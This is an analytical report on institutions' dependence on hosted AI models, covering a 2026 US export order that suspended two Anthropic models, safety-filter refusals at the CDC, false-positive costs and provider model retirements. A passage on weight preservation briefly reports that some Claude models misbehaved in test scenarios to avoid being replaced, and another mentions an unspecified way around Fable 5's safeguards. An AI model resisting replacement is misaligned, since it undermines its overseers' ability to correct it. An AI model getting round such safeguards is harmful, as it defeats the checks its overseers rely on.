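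The evidence mostly supports Anthropic's view of how large the danger was. Anthropic later tested a range of other models, some much weaker, and all could do the most worrying thing in Amazon's report. Anthropic had a stake in the result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same argument in an open letter. Still, Anthropic had given officials some reason for alarm by describing its first Mythos model as too dangerous for broad release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who remarked that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

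The worry is easier to understand than the choice of an export control. American criminals could exploit a faulty safeguard as easily as foreign criminals could, and the order did not cover OpenAI's models, which had shown comparable abilities. An administration official gave another reason in Axios' *Scoop*, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. That would explain why American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, but it has little to do with a flaw in Fable 5. Hegseth publicly linked the order to his own fight with Anthropic, although the administration denied any connection.

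### How an export control reaches a hosted model

US export law governs the movement of goods, software and technical information across borders, but a hosted model's weights stay on servers in the United States. Only the use of the model crosses the border, as Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

The law also covers some transfers inside the country. Under the "deemed export" rule, anyone who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. An engineer in Texas who gives a controlled design to a French colleague without permanent residence needs a licence, just as they would to send the design to France. Lutnick's letter covered both sending the models abroad and releasing them to foreign nationals in the United States.

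The department imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. Such letters take effect at once, without the public consultation a new rule normally needs. The department had used them fairly regularly to stop chip exports to particular buyers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that no other agency had reviewed the letter. According to S&P Global (2026), he explained that these letters, unlike licences, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

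It is doubtful that answering someone's prompt "releases" a model to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the user sees only text, never the weights or source code. The department wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The best counterargument is that a competitor can distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and the deemed export rule expressly excludes finished programs.

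Rozenshtein also considers the argument that an answer might itself count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. That could justify blocking certain answers, but it is a poor basis for blocking a whole model. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not cover it. Commerce also relied on a provision about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, which is an odd basis for cutting off Canadians.

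No court settled the question. The plaintiff in the one customer lawsuit, described below, dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Even a strong legal argument was of little use to customers in June, because the letter took effect immediately, disobeying it carried penalties, and Anthropic complied within hours while saying that the order was wrong.

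### Why a rule about foreigners stopped the service for Americans

Anthropic could have kept serving Americans only if it had known which users were American. It does not collect that information, according to the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Even a passport check would have wrongly blocked permanent residents, who were exempt.

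Business customers were even harder to sort. Their requests often come from software, with no named person attached, and one account may serve staff in several countries. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a company could breach such an order if an internal tool or automated agent passed a foreign employee's request to the model.

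Anthropic had only ninety minutes' notice, so it could serve either everyone, which was illegal, or no one. This made the cut-off much wider than the order required. With a few months' notice, Anthropic might have asked business customers to certify who used their accounts. Reddie adds that the total shutdown may also have had a political purpose, which is plausible because it gave American customers a reason to complain to their own government.

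### Who lost the models

The cut-off quickly reached customers who had no contract with Anthropic. Amazon told users of Bedrock, its hosted-model service, that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to the copy of the notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, on the day of the order (GitHub, 2026).

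People who picked Fable 5 in the chat tool of GitLab, a platform for software developers, got an error message. GitLab's incident record, *Duo* (2026), describes sustained errors until engineers removed the model from the product. Users had to select another model by hand, and neither GitLab nor Anthropic was free to restore the service.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose, California, company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the US government rather than its supplier, Anthropic, on 23 June. Some of Legion's developers are Canadians who work from Canada. In its complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion said that Anthropic "took no independent action to restrict Legion's access". Legion claimed a contractual right to Fable 5 and said the model was "integral" to building and running its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech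 sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes Legion calling the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". That is a strong claim about a product that had been on sale for three days, and press accounts of the suit give no figure for the loss. Legion argued that a young company cannot regain ground lost during a suspension, but it fell behind only competitors that had built on something else, because every competitor using Fable 5 lost access the same evening.

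Public bodies lost access too. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, was partway through evaluating the two models. The European Commission had recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models. During the shutdown, such institutions could not use the models to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the Financial Times that this was exactly when allies were supposed to be using the technology for cyber defence.

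The US government may have spared itself some of this. Officials and company executives told the same newspaper that the Pentagon and other federal agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models.

### What limited the harm

Few institutions can rebuild their work around a model in three days, and some had not yet switched it on. GitHub released Fable 5 gradually and left it off for business accounts until an administrator enabled it. Customers also had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for up to thirty days, a condition that cautious legal departments would probably have wanted to study first.

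All the other Claude models kept working, including Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's best general model until that week. A GitLab user could switch to one of them in seconds. Customers had no notice, but many could switch almost immediately and so had almost no gap in service. They lost only the difference in quality between Fable 5 and an older model, for less than three weeks.

A bank or a hospital cannot always switch models just by selecting another one. Greenberg Traurig advises organizations to consider, before they send work to a substitute, whether their own policies, promises to customers, data rules or sector regulations call for a new review. The firm also singles out systems that adopt the newest model automatically, whose owners could have come to depend on Fable 5 without anyone deciding to.

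An order that covered every Claude model would have been far worse. The invented customer in the first section's worked example loses $1.5 million for each month without service and needs four months to switch. Nineteen days without any Claude model would cost it a little under $1 million. With hindsight, it should have waited, because switching without notice would cost $9 million in total and would be cheaper only if the outage lasted more than six months.

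On 12 June, customers could not have known how long the suspension would last. The order had no published end date, and the best guide was an official's remark to Axios that the government might be ready "in the next few weeks". Customers had to choose between paying for a move they might not need and waiting, perhaps for months, for a model that might not come back. The Atlantic Council's article proposes that emergency orders expire after thirty days unless the government renews them with new evidence. That limit would not have shortened this suspension, which lasted nineteen days, but it would have given customers a date to plan around.

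### Power held by the provider's government

Foreign institutions could get the models back only through Washington. The British government asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The European Union also negotiated with the White House, because Anthropic could not grant it access. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, protested that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk' after US AI order* (2026).

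Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council published *Dependence Day?* (2026), which described the order as the arrival of a "kill switch" that Europeans had often discussed. It noted that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after a US executive order, and that Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost American digital services after the United States sanctioned him in 2025. The United States had chosen a particular target in each of those cases, but the June order treated NATO allies and rivals alike, and politicians as far apart as France's Gabriel Attal and the Netherlands' Geert Wilders responded by calling for European AI, according to *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026).

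Washington demanded nothing of Anthropic's customers, so the order was an odd way to change their behavior. A hospital in Lyon, for example, could not have regained Fable 5 by conceding something. Anthropic made concessions instead, including a stricter safety filter on the restored model. Still, institutions abroad now have to consider whether they could lose access to a model in a dispute with Washington.

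The approved American organisations were only a little more secure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that when Lutnick restored their access on 26 June, he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Until he lifted the controls four days later, they used Mythos 5 at his discretion, which is very close to what Pettit means by domination.

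Buying from a second American company would have given partial protection at best, because the US government has authority over that company too. The order named only Anthropic's models, so in mid-June an institution with an OpenAI contract could have used OpenAI's models instead. But later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to a small number of approved partners, according to SC Media UK. Kessler told Congress in July that AI companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the government's review process, which is officially voluntary.

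The alternatives outside American control were limited. According to German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the most capable Chinese models reportedly did most of what Fable 5 could do but were well short of Mythos 5. A ministry that adopted one would also depend on Beijing instead. Europe had "no real answer" (Fortune, 2026). In June, a European agency's switching time for the strongest security models was therefore the time someone outside the United States would need to build an equivalent.

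## When the model refuses: the CDC in 2025 and the filters on Fable 5

The June export order took two models away from every customer at once. A refusal blocks only one request, so people outside the office that made the request may never hear about it. In 2025, Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency.

### Refused prompts at the CDC

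The main public account of the CDC refusals is a single paragraph in an order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon. The CDC was using the general commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov, so the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic's head of public sector stated that once the company knew of the problem, it worked promptly with outside partners and the government so that the CDC could use the model in a way that suited its mission and expertise.

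The court did not record when the problem began, how many prompts failed, what they were about or what work they delayed. In an email from the contract talks with the Pentagon, Anthropic called the problem "now almost resolved". Those emails began on 4 December 2025, so part of the problem lasted at least until then. The claim that the problem was fixed promptly comes from Anthropic. The court added only that nothing in the record showed that the CDC was dissatisfied with the outcome or suspected malice or negligence.

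The government's lawyers cited the episode repeatedly. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, had a similar worry about combat. He recalled asking what would follow if "some refusal happened for the next fight", according to Fortune (2026). The CDC episode only modestly supports that fear, since the military's Claude Gov has no blocking filter.

The refusals came without notice, and the CDC needed Anthropic's help to end them. This was at most a mild case of an unwritten veto, because Anthropic wanted nothing from the CDC and no one at the company seems to have meant to stop the agency's work.

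The CDC might have turned to a competitor, though switching might have made some work harder. When its parent department disabled Claude in March 2026, on the president's orders, staff still had ChatGPT and Gemini. An employee of the Food and Drug Administration, part of the same department, told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that "there is no substitute" for Claude in serious scientific work, and that reviewers had spent a year learning to write prompts. One anonymous employee's account is weak evidence, but it fits Xu and colleagues' account of learning-based lock-in.

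### Training and filters

A refusal can come from the model itself. Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain requests, and that tendency becomes part of the model's parameters, so every customer who uses that version gets it. Anthropic cannot patch the parameters the way a software firm patches a program; according to the district court, it has to train a new model to replace the old one.

A refusal can also come from a safety classifier, a filter that works outside the model. To build one, Anthropic writes rules about what to allow and block, prepares training examples from them, trains the classifier on those examples and tests the result. It can revise this smaller system in weeks without changing the main model. It can also give different customers different filters, which is how Fable 5 and Mythos 5 can be the same model with different limits.

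How long a repair takes depends largely on whether the refusal comes from the model's training or from a filter. The D.C. Circuit attributed the CDC's trouble to restrictions trained into Claude, while the district court did not identify the layer responsible. The repair points at least as much to a filter, because Anthropic restored the CDC's work without, as far as the court recorded, training a new model. Anthropic may instead have moved the agency to another version of Claude.

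When Fable 5's filters block a request, the user usually gets a weaker answer instead of none. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to distill the model. At launch, when a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered in Fable 5's place and the user saw a notice. Anthropic called this a far better experience than an outright refusal, which is fair for someone asking a single question but may not hold for automated work. In the company's own benchmark runs, Fable 5 scored zero on any computer-use task that triggered the safeguards.

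### Why a provider blocks harmless requests

Dangerous and useful requests can look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect people against. A classifier that processes only the text of a question often cannot distinguish a useful purpose from a dangerous one.

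Anthropic has some evidence that the danger is growing. It asked several models to predict how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a simple virus used to deliver gene therapies. Its strongest models beat specialised protein software without any training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, but this result is still a long way from a weapon, since Anthropic says shell assembly is the simplest such trait to predict. Anthropic also judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help that they could not find elsewhere, and it cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably keep offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

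Anthropic therefore sets the classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably benign, and calls this band of requests the safety margin. Only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin also limits the damage from mistakes, because a user who gets slightly past the filter will usually reach only harmless material.

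The logic is easy to put in numbers. Let p be the chance that a request is dangerous, H the harm from answering a dangerous one and C the cost of blocking an honest one. Blocking does less damage than answering whenever

p × H > (1 − p) × C

With invented values of $10 million for H and $10 for C, the filter should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous. It could stop several hundred thousand honest requests for each dangerous one and still do more good than harm.

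The value of C is the weak point. The customer bears that cost, while the provider would take much of the blame for a catastrophe, so the provider has a reason to set C too low. Losing annoyed customers would push the provider to set C higher, but only if those customers are able to leave. For a laboratory tracing an outbreak, a day's delay could cost far more than $10. The same filter serves both that laboratory and a student doing homework.

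The US government also influenced what the filters block. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports, citing a US official, that the government ran its own tests after Amazon warned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic then worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, the technique had exposed nothing beyond routine defensive security work. If so, the new classifier added little safety, and its main benefit was to help end the June shutdown. A software firm in Leeds that lost Fable 5 in the middle of a debugging session had no say in that arrangement.

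By contrast, biologists lost nothing they already had when Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked, so that limit was more like a term of sale than a veto. Anthropic said the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months.

### How often honest work fails

A false positive is a block on a harmless request. Anthropic's announcements about Fable 5 include several related figures, but no overall false-positive rate.

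| Date in 2026 | Change | Published effect |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch of Fable 5 | Safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average |
| 30 June | New cybersecurity classifier | More false positives in routine coding, with no figure |
| 7 August | Narrower biology filter | About 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in testing |
| September | Launch of Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool |

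The 5% figure includes blocks on truly dangerous requests, and one session can contain many requests. The later figures are reductions from an unstated level. An 85% cut turns 1,000 blocks into 150, but a hospital can't judge whether 150 is a lot without knowing how many requests its staff made.

Averages also hide the fact that a family doctor would have noticed a great improvement after the August update, while a virologist at the CDC might have noticed none. The update mostly unblocked everyday questions, such as what a lab result means or what might explain a symptom, and some clinical work. Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

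Suppose an agency sends 10,000 legitimate requests a day and the filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of them, or 50. If the agency has 100 departments that send 100 requests each, and the blocks fall evenly, each department loses one request every two days. Staff would complain and try again. If all 50 blocks fall on the pathogen laboratory, it loses half its requests and will probably stop using the tool. The agency's managers see a 99.5% success rate in both cases, and they would not move the whole agency to a new supplier over a 0.5% failure rate.

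Even if false blocks were spread evenly across requests, they would cause more trouble in long automated tasks. If a task takes 20 requests, each with an independent 0.5% chance of a false block, about one task in ten will hit at least one. In practice the chances are not independent, because the steps of one task share a subject, so most tasks would run without a block and those on a sensitive subject would fail repeatedly.

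Limits on a model can affect a few organisations far more than others. At launch, Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with some work on developing AI models. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would affect roughly 30% of their requests or more. If they sent more than average, the share would be smaller but still far above 0.03%.

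Researchers who fall back to an older model may lose a good deal. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the company's protein specialists sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, and that nearly half of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed bound to their targets, compared with the usual 10–15%. These results come from the company that sells the models and do not measure the gap between Mythos and Opus, but they suggest that the blocked subjects include some of the most valuable work the models can do.

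### Vetted users, appeals and notices

The fix for the CDC was in effect an exception for one trusted customer. Anthropic now runs two programmes that make such exceptions more systematically. Its Cyber Verification Program lets approved security teams use some Claude models with looser cybersecurity filters. The Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government, gives approved researchers Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to professional work. Vetting is the most promising remedy for an institution like the CDC, because the provider knows who is asking and doesn't have to guess from the wording of a question. Vetting would not stop a malicious employee of an approved laboratory, which is a reason to keep some filters even there.

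Vetting has been slow so far. On 9 June Anthropic expected to admit some biomedical researchers and companies within weeks. In August it reported its first participants, but most biology and chemistry researchers were still limited to its Opus models. When Fable 5.1 launched in September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, and Anthropic was discussing wider access with the government. A public health institute in Paris could register its interest on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos access* page and wait to hear whether it might be eligible.

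Approval can also deepen dependence. An institution vetted by one provider would presumably have to pass another's vetting before moving sensitive work there, so switching would take longer. Whoever grants an exception can usually withdraw it, so a laboratory that organises its research around special access has more to lose from a quarrel with the provider, or with Washington, than one that never had it.

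Appeals have received less attention. Anthropic invites feedback and has narrowed its filters after complaints, but its announcements describe no procedure for contesting a particular block and no deadline for an answer. The CDC could rely on a large government and a company eager for federal business to resolve its problem. A county health office that gets Claude through a records vendor would have to persuade the vendor to take up its case. A useful appeal process would give such an office a human reviewer and a fixed deadline for a reply, soon enough that its work could wait. Attackers might use appeals to learn what the filters block, so a provider could reasonably limit them to organisations whose identity it has checked.

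Notifying customers of blocked requests is easier, and Fable 5's visible fallbacks show that a provider can do it. A hospital that sees each block can count them by department and find clusters that an overall rate would hide. But managers won't learn of these clusters if the notices appear only on one nurse's screen or go only to the vendor, so the notices have to reach someone who counts them.

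Under its launch limits on AI development, Fable 5 would keep answering, but less effectively, and would not tell the user. Critics quoted by Fortune (2026) objected that a tool should either do what a user asks or tell them that it won't. Anthropic defended the measure as a way to avoid speeding up the people most willing to break its terms, and a warning would presumably have prompted some of them to look for a way around it. That argument has some force against a competitor copying the model, but it would be a poor reason to treat a hospital or a health agency the same way. A doctor who unknowingly gets a deliberately weakened answer may act on it instead of asking a colleague or another model, as they could after a refusal.

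## What happens when a provider retires a model

When a provider retires a model, it announces a date in advance by which every customer still using that model has to move to another, whereas a refusal takes an institution by surprise. Providers eventually retire most hosted models, usually without any dispute, so retirement is the most common test of whether a customer can switch before the deadline.

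### From announcement to shutdown

To retire a model version, the provider first declares it "deprecated", sets a shutdown date and usually recommends a replacement. The model works as before during the notice period, which gives customers time to change the model's name in their software, test the replacement on their own work and adjust for any differences in its output. After the shutdown date, every request to the old model fails. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a request to a retired Claude model returns error 404, the code a web server gives for a missing page.

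A developer who builds on an ordinary software library, a package of ready-made code, has a copy that still runs after its maintainers stop updating it, so the developer can put off moving to a replacement for years. A customer of a hosted model has no such copy. It can "pin" its software to one dated version so that the answers don't shift from month to month, but that version still becomes unavailable on the shutdown date. The Pentagon could keep an old version of Claude in service because Anthropic had no way to switch it off, but few customers have such an arrangement.

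Notice of a model's retirement may not reach the people who need it. Anthropic emails customers who use a model through its own API, but tells those who use a cloud platform to check the dates themselves. Amazon's Bedrock sets its own retirement dates for Claude models, and OpenAI's models can also have several dates. One version of GPT-4o stopped on 31 March 2026 for standard deployments on Microsoft's cloud and on 1 October for other kinds, according to an answer on Microsoft's support site. OpenAI itself kept that version running until 23 October.

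Resellers and software vendors add further steps between the provider and the user. DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* generally gives the cloud company's customers 14 days' notice before a model stops. Make, which sells automated workflows, warned its users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow calling Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date. An office that had set up such a workflow a year earlier, and perhaps forgotten which model it used, had to read Make's notice to learn that the workflow would fail.

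### How much notice customers get

OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, according to *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), an empirical study of retirements. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. It also publishes the earliest possible retirement date for each active model, normally a year after release.

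In autumn 2024, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice for retiring any model outside the Claude 1 family, which is longer than it promises now. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was on sale under that promise, but Anthropic gave customers 76 days' notice before retiring it in 2025. A provider can therefore shorten its notice period after customers have committed to a model, unless a contract or law sets a minimum.

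Google's practice depends on the service. On its business cloud, as of May 2026, Google announced a model's retirement date only once the next stable version was out, and blocked new users from the model a month before that date. On the Gemini API, its service for developers, Google has begun substituting newer models instead of simply shutting old ones down. On 8 October 2026, it started sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The older model had been generally available for eight weeks, and Google's release notes contain no earlier warning.

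Google also retired Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 18 September it wrote that its 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available "until further notice". It announced the retirement on 2 November, effective 1 December, according to the copy of Google's announcements in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Google now sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash and bills them at the newer model's rates.

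| Model | Announced | Took or takes effect | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 21 January 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 181 days |
| Claude Opus 3 | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 76 days |
| GPT-4, o1 and others | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 184 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (rerouted) | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 29 days |
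| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon (rerouted) | 1 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 14 days |

Replacing a retired model with a substitute is better than returning an error message for a shop's chatbot, but it can cause problems for an institution that has to know which model produced a result. Staff will notice an error, but they may not notice a substitution, even as the answers shift. A hospital that must check a model again before clinical use could end up using an unchecked one. Substitution doesn't reliably prevent failures either. Google lists several changes between Gemini 2.5 Pro and its successor that can break existing software.

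### Why providers retire models, and what they keep

Providers retire models mainly because of the cost of running them. Anthropic explained in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that the cost and complexity of serving models to the public grow roughly in line with the number of models. A version with few remaining users still ties up machines that could run a newer one. OpenAI gave a different reason for its 2026 shutdowns, telling customers in an email that it wanted "to improve reliability and simplify model selection". The email is reproduced in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

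These are good reasons to retire models eventually, but they explain much less well why one company gives 60 days' notice and another gives six months. Kim argues that longer notice would cost providers little because few customers leave after a retirement anyway. This omits the cost of the machines needed to run the old model for another four months, though OpenAI's policy suggests that a large provider can afford it.

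In November 2025 Anthropic also committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the loss to users and researchers when a model is withdrawn and, more speculatively, the possible welfare of the models. It also cited safety, because some Claude models had misbehaved in fictional test scenarios to avoid being replaced.

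Preserving a retired model's weights doesn't give customers access to it. Anthropic hasn't promised to run the weights again, hand over a copy or reopen an old model for a customer in trouble, though it hopes to make past models available again at some point and is exploring doing so for a few. Its promise to preserve the weights also lapses if the company fails, when a customer might need them most. Preservation does keep retirement reversible, so a regulator or a large customer could still ask for a model back.

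### The shutdown of 23 October 2026

OpenAI's October shutdown was the largest any provider had announced, according to Kim. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) counts eleven base models and six entries for fine-tuned models, and dates the announcement to 22 April. The list included versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, along with the reasoning models o1, o3-mini and o4-mini. Some customers had pinned a dated version to keep their results reproducible.

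Customers who had paid for fine-tuning were in the worst position, because a fine-tuned model stops working when its base model is retired. OpenAI's page still carried two sentences from 2023 saying that fine-tuned versions of retired models were "not affected", which was true of those earlier retirements but not of this one. Customers could retrain on a newer base model, but only until 6 January 2027, when OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs. After that, any customer that has not retrained will have to do without fine-tuning or get it from another provider.

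The shutdown went ahead on schedule. Four days later, in the Brazilian trade press report *Fim de uma era*, Batista (2026) wrote that it affected developers who had written a model's name into their code, their automations or a third-party platform. OpenAI recommended a replacement for each model, but Batista warns that answers, costs and limits may differ. Batista does not say how many applications broke.

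On 14 January 2027, OpenAI will also remove versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller variants. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) warns website owners that a plugin they installed may run on one of these models. On OpenAI's developer forum, one customer complained that these removals came "without required notice", and another complained that an emailed shutdown date for speech models was missing from the public list.

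### How Kim measured late migration

Kim, a researcher at Myongji University in Seoul, studied what customers do when a retirement date arrives. Developers publish their code on GitHub and describe each recorded change, or commit, in a short message. Kim searched for messages that combined the name of a retired model or service with words such as "migrate" or "shutdown". After removing copied projects, Kim had 22,555 commits dated between 2024 and September 2026, from 17,703 repositories, or code projects.

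Kim then compared the commits with the official retirement dates of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and dropped those that moved to the retired model instead of away from it. That left 5,139 matches. Kim measured timing using the 3,933 that concerned models already shut down, and counted a migration as late if the developer committed it after the shutdown date. The timing results exclude the October 2026 shutdown because it had not yet happened.

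Keyword searches also match commits that aren't migrations, such as updates to a list of available models. Two researchers therefore independently labelled a sample of 300 matched commits. They agreed closely on most questions, with kappa scores of 0.89 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Only 62% of the sample were real migrations. The share was lower among commits made before a shutdown than after it, so the raw data overstated the proportion of migrations that developers made before a shutdown.

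Kim corrected for this by weighting each group of commits by the fraction that were real migrations. In an example with invented rates, 28 of 100 commits were made before the shutdown and 72 after it, and 45% of the early ones and 80% of the late ones are real migrations. That leaves about 13 early migrations and 58 late ones, so 82% of the real migrations were late, compared with 72% of all the commits. Kim's correction used separate rates for each provider and also moved the estimate from 72% to 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%.

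The median migration came 39 days after shutdown. Of the late migrations, only 9% came within a week of shutdown and 55% within three months. Popular projects did no better than unknown ones. Experience didn't help much either. The 85 repositories that went through two or more retirements were late 73% of the time at both the first and the later ones, though they migrated sooner after the later shutdowns.

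Kim's abstract goes further than the evidence when it says the late migrations came after the application had started to fail. When the two researchers read the real migrations that came after a shutdown, they classed 40% as repairs to a working product, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault, and the rest as tidying up. Some developers may not have mentioned the fault, and some applications may not have been in use. On these figures, about a third of all real migrations were clear cases of repair after a shutdown.

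### Whether longer notice helps

Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice before retiring its models, and 89% of migrations from them were late, compared with 66% for OpenAI's models. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for the Assistants API, a service for building chatbots and similar tools, only 13% were late. Short notice also produced a rush of emergency work. In the week after three of Anthropic's shutdowns, developers made 25 times as many fixes as in a typical week beforehand, compared with about twice as many after the Assistants API closed.

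Kim estimated the relationship with a logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. With the corrected weights, the coefficient on the logarithm of the notice period was −1.36. This means that

new odds of being late = old odds × (new notice ÷ old notice)^−1.36

If 89% of migrations are late with 60 days' notice, the odds of a late migration are about 8.1 to 1. A year's notice is 6.08 times as long, so the odds are multiplied by 6.08 to the power −1.36, or about 0.09. That lowers them to about 0.7 to 1, which means 41% of migrations are late. The same calculation gives 64% for six months' notice.

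The regression shows how lateness varied with the length of notice in these projects, but it can't establish that notice caused the difference. Every notice in the data shorter than 90 days came from Anthropic, and every one longer than 120 days came from OpenAI. If Anthropic's customers differ from OpenAI's in some other way, such as by running more abandoned experiments, the regression would wrongly attribute the resulting difference in lateness to notice.

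The results for single retirements are also untidy.

| Retired model or service | Notice | Migrations after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 days | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 days | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 days | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 days | 59% |
| GPT-4 Vision preview | 183 days | 97% |
| GPT-4o Realtime preview | 234 days | 71% |
| Assistants API | 365 days | 13% |

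Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest of Anthropic's notices in the study and the worst result. Two OpenAI models with almost identical notice ended up at 59% and 97%. Across the 13 retirements Kim compared, longer notice tended to go with less lateness, but the rank correlation of −0.53 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The regression result looks far more certain because it counts thousands of commits, but all the developers facing one retirement had the same notice, so the evidence is closer to 13 cases than to thousands.

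The only case with a year's notice, the Assistants API, came in at 13%, much better than the 41% in the calculation. The most likely reason is that developers had to rewrite part of their software instead of just swapping one model name for another, and they schedule a job of that size. A year's notice for an ordinary model might well produce a worse result. This case also pulls the regression line down, so the estimated effect of notice would probably be smaller without it.

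A long notice may also need a firm date. Google published an earliest possible shutdown date for Gemini 2.0 Flash a year ahead, then set the shutdown for 31 March 2026 and later postponed it to 1 June. Kim dates the postponement to early March, but Google's release notes give the June date under 18 February. Developers moved off the model at a steady 23 to 29 commits a week from February to July, with no rush before or after the deadline. They may have learned not to take the date seriously, or Google may have switched the model off gradually.

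### What breaks and what repair costs

Failures were most common after Anthropic's short notices. The two researchers found breakages in 63% of real migrations from Anthropic's models after a shutdown, compared with 29% for Google's and 19% for OpenAI's. Usually the feature stopped with an error. Sometimes changing the model's name was not enough, because the new model rejected a setting that the old one had accepted.

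The silent failures are more worrying. In 14 of 180 real migrations, or 8%, the software caught the error and carried on, returning an apology, an empty result or a made-up one. One application that identified dog breeds from photographs answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Another project's AI analysis had failed unnoticed for weeks. An obvious outage would be much better for a benefits office, because staff would at least know to go back to doing the work by hand.

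The repairs were mostly small. Kim sorted the projects by what the changed code did, and the work required rose steeply with how much the developers had built around the model.

| Type of application | Share of projects | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 78% | 2 | 6 |
| Agents that use software tools | 13% | 5 | 63 |
| Search over stored documents | 8% | 7 | 155 |
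| Fine-tuned model | 2% | 14 | 693 |

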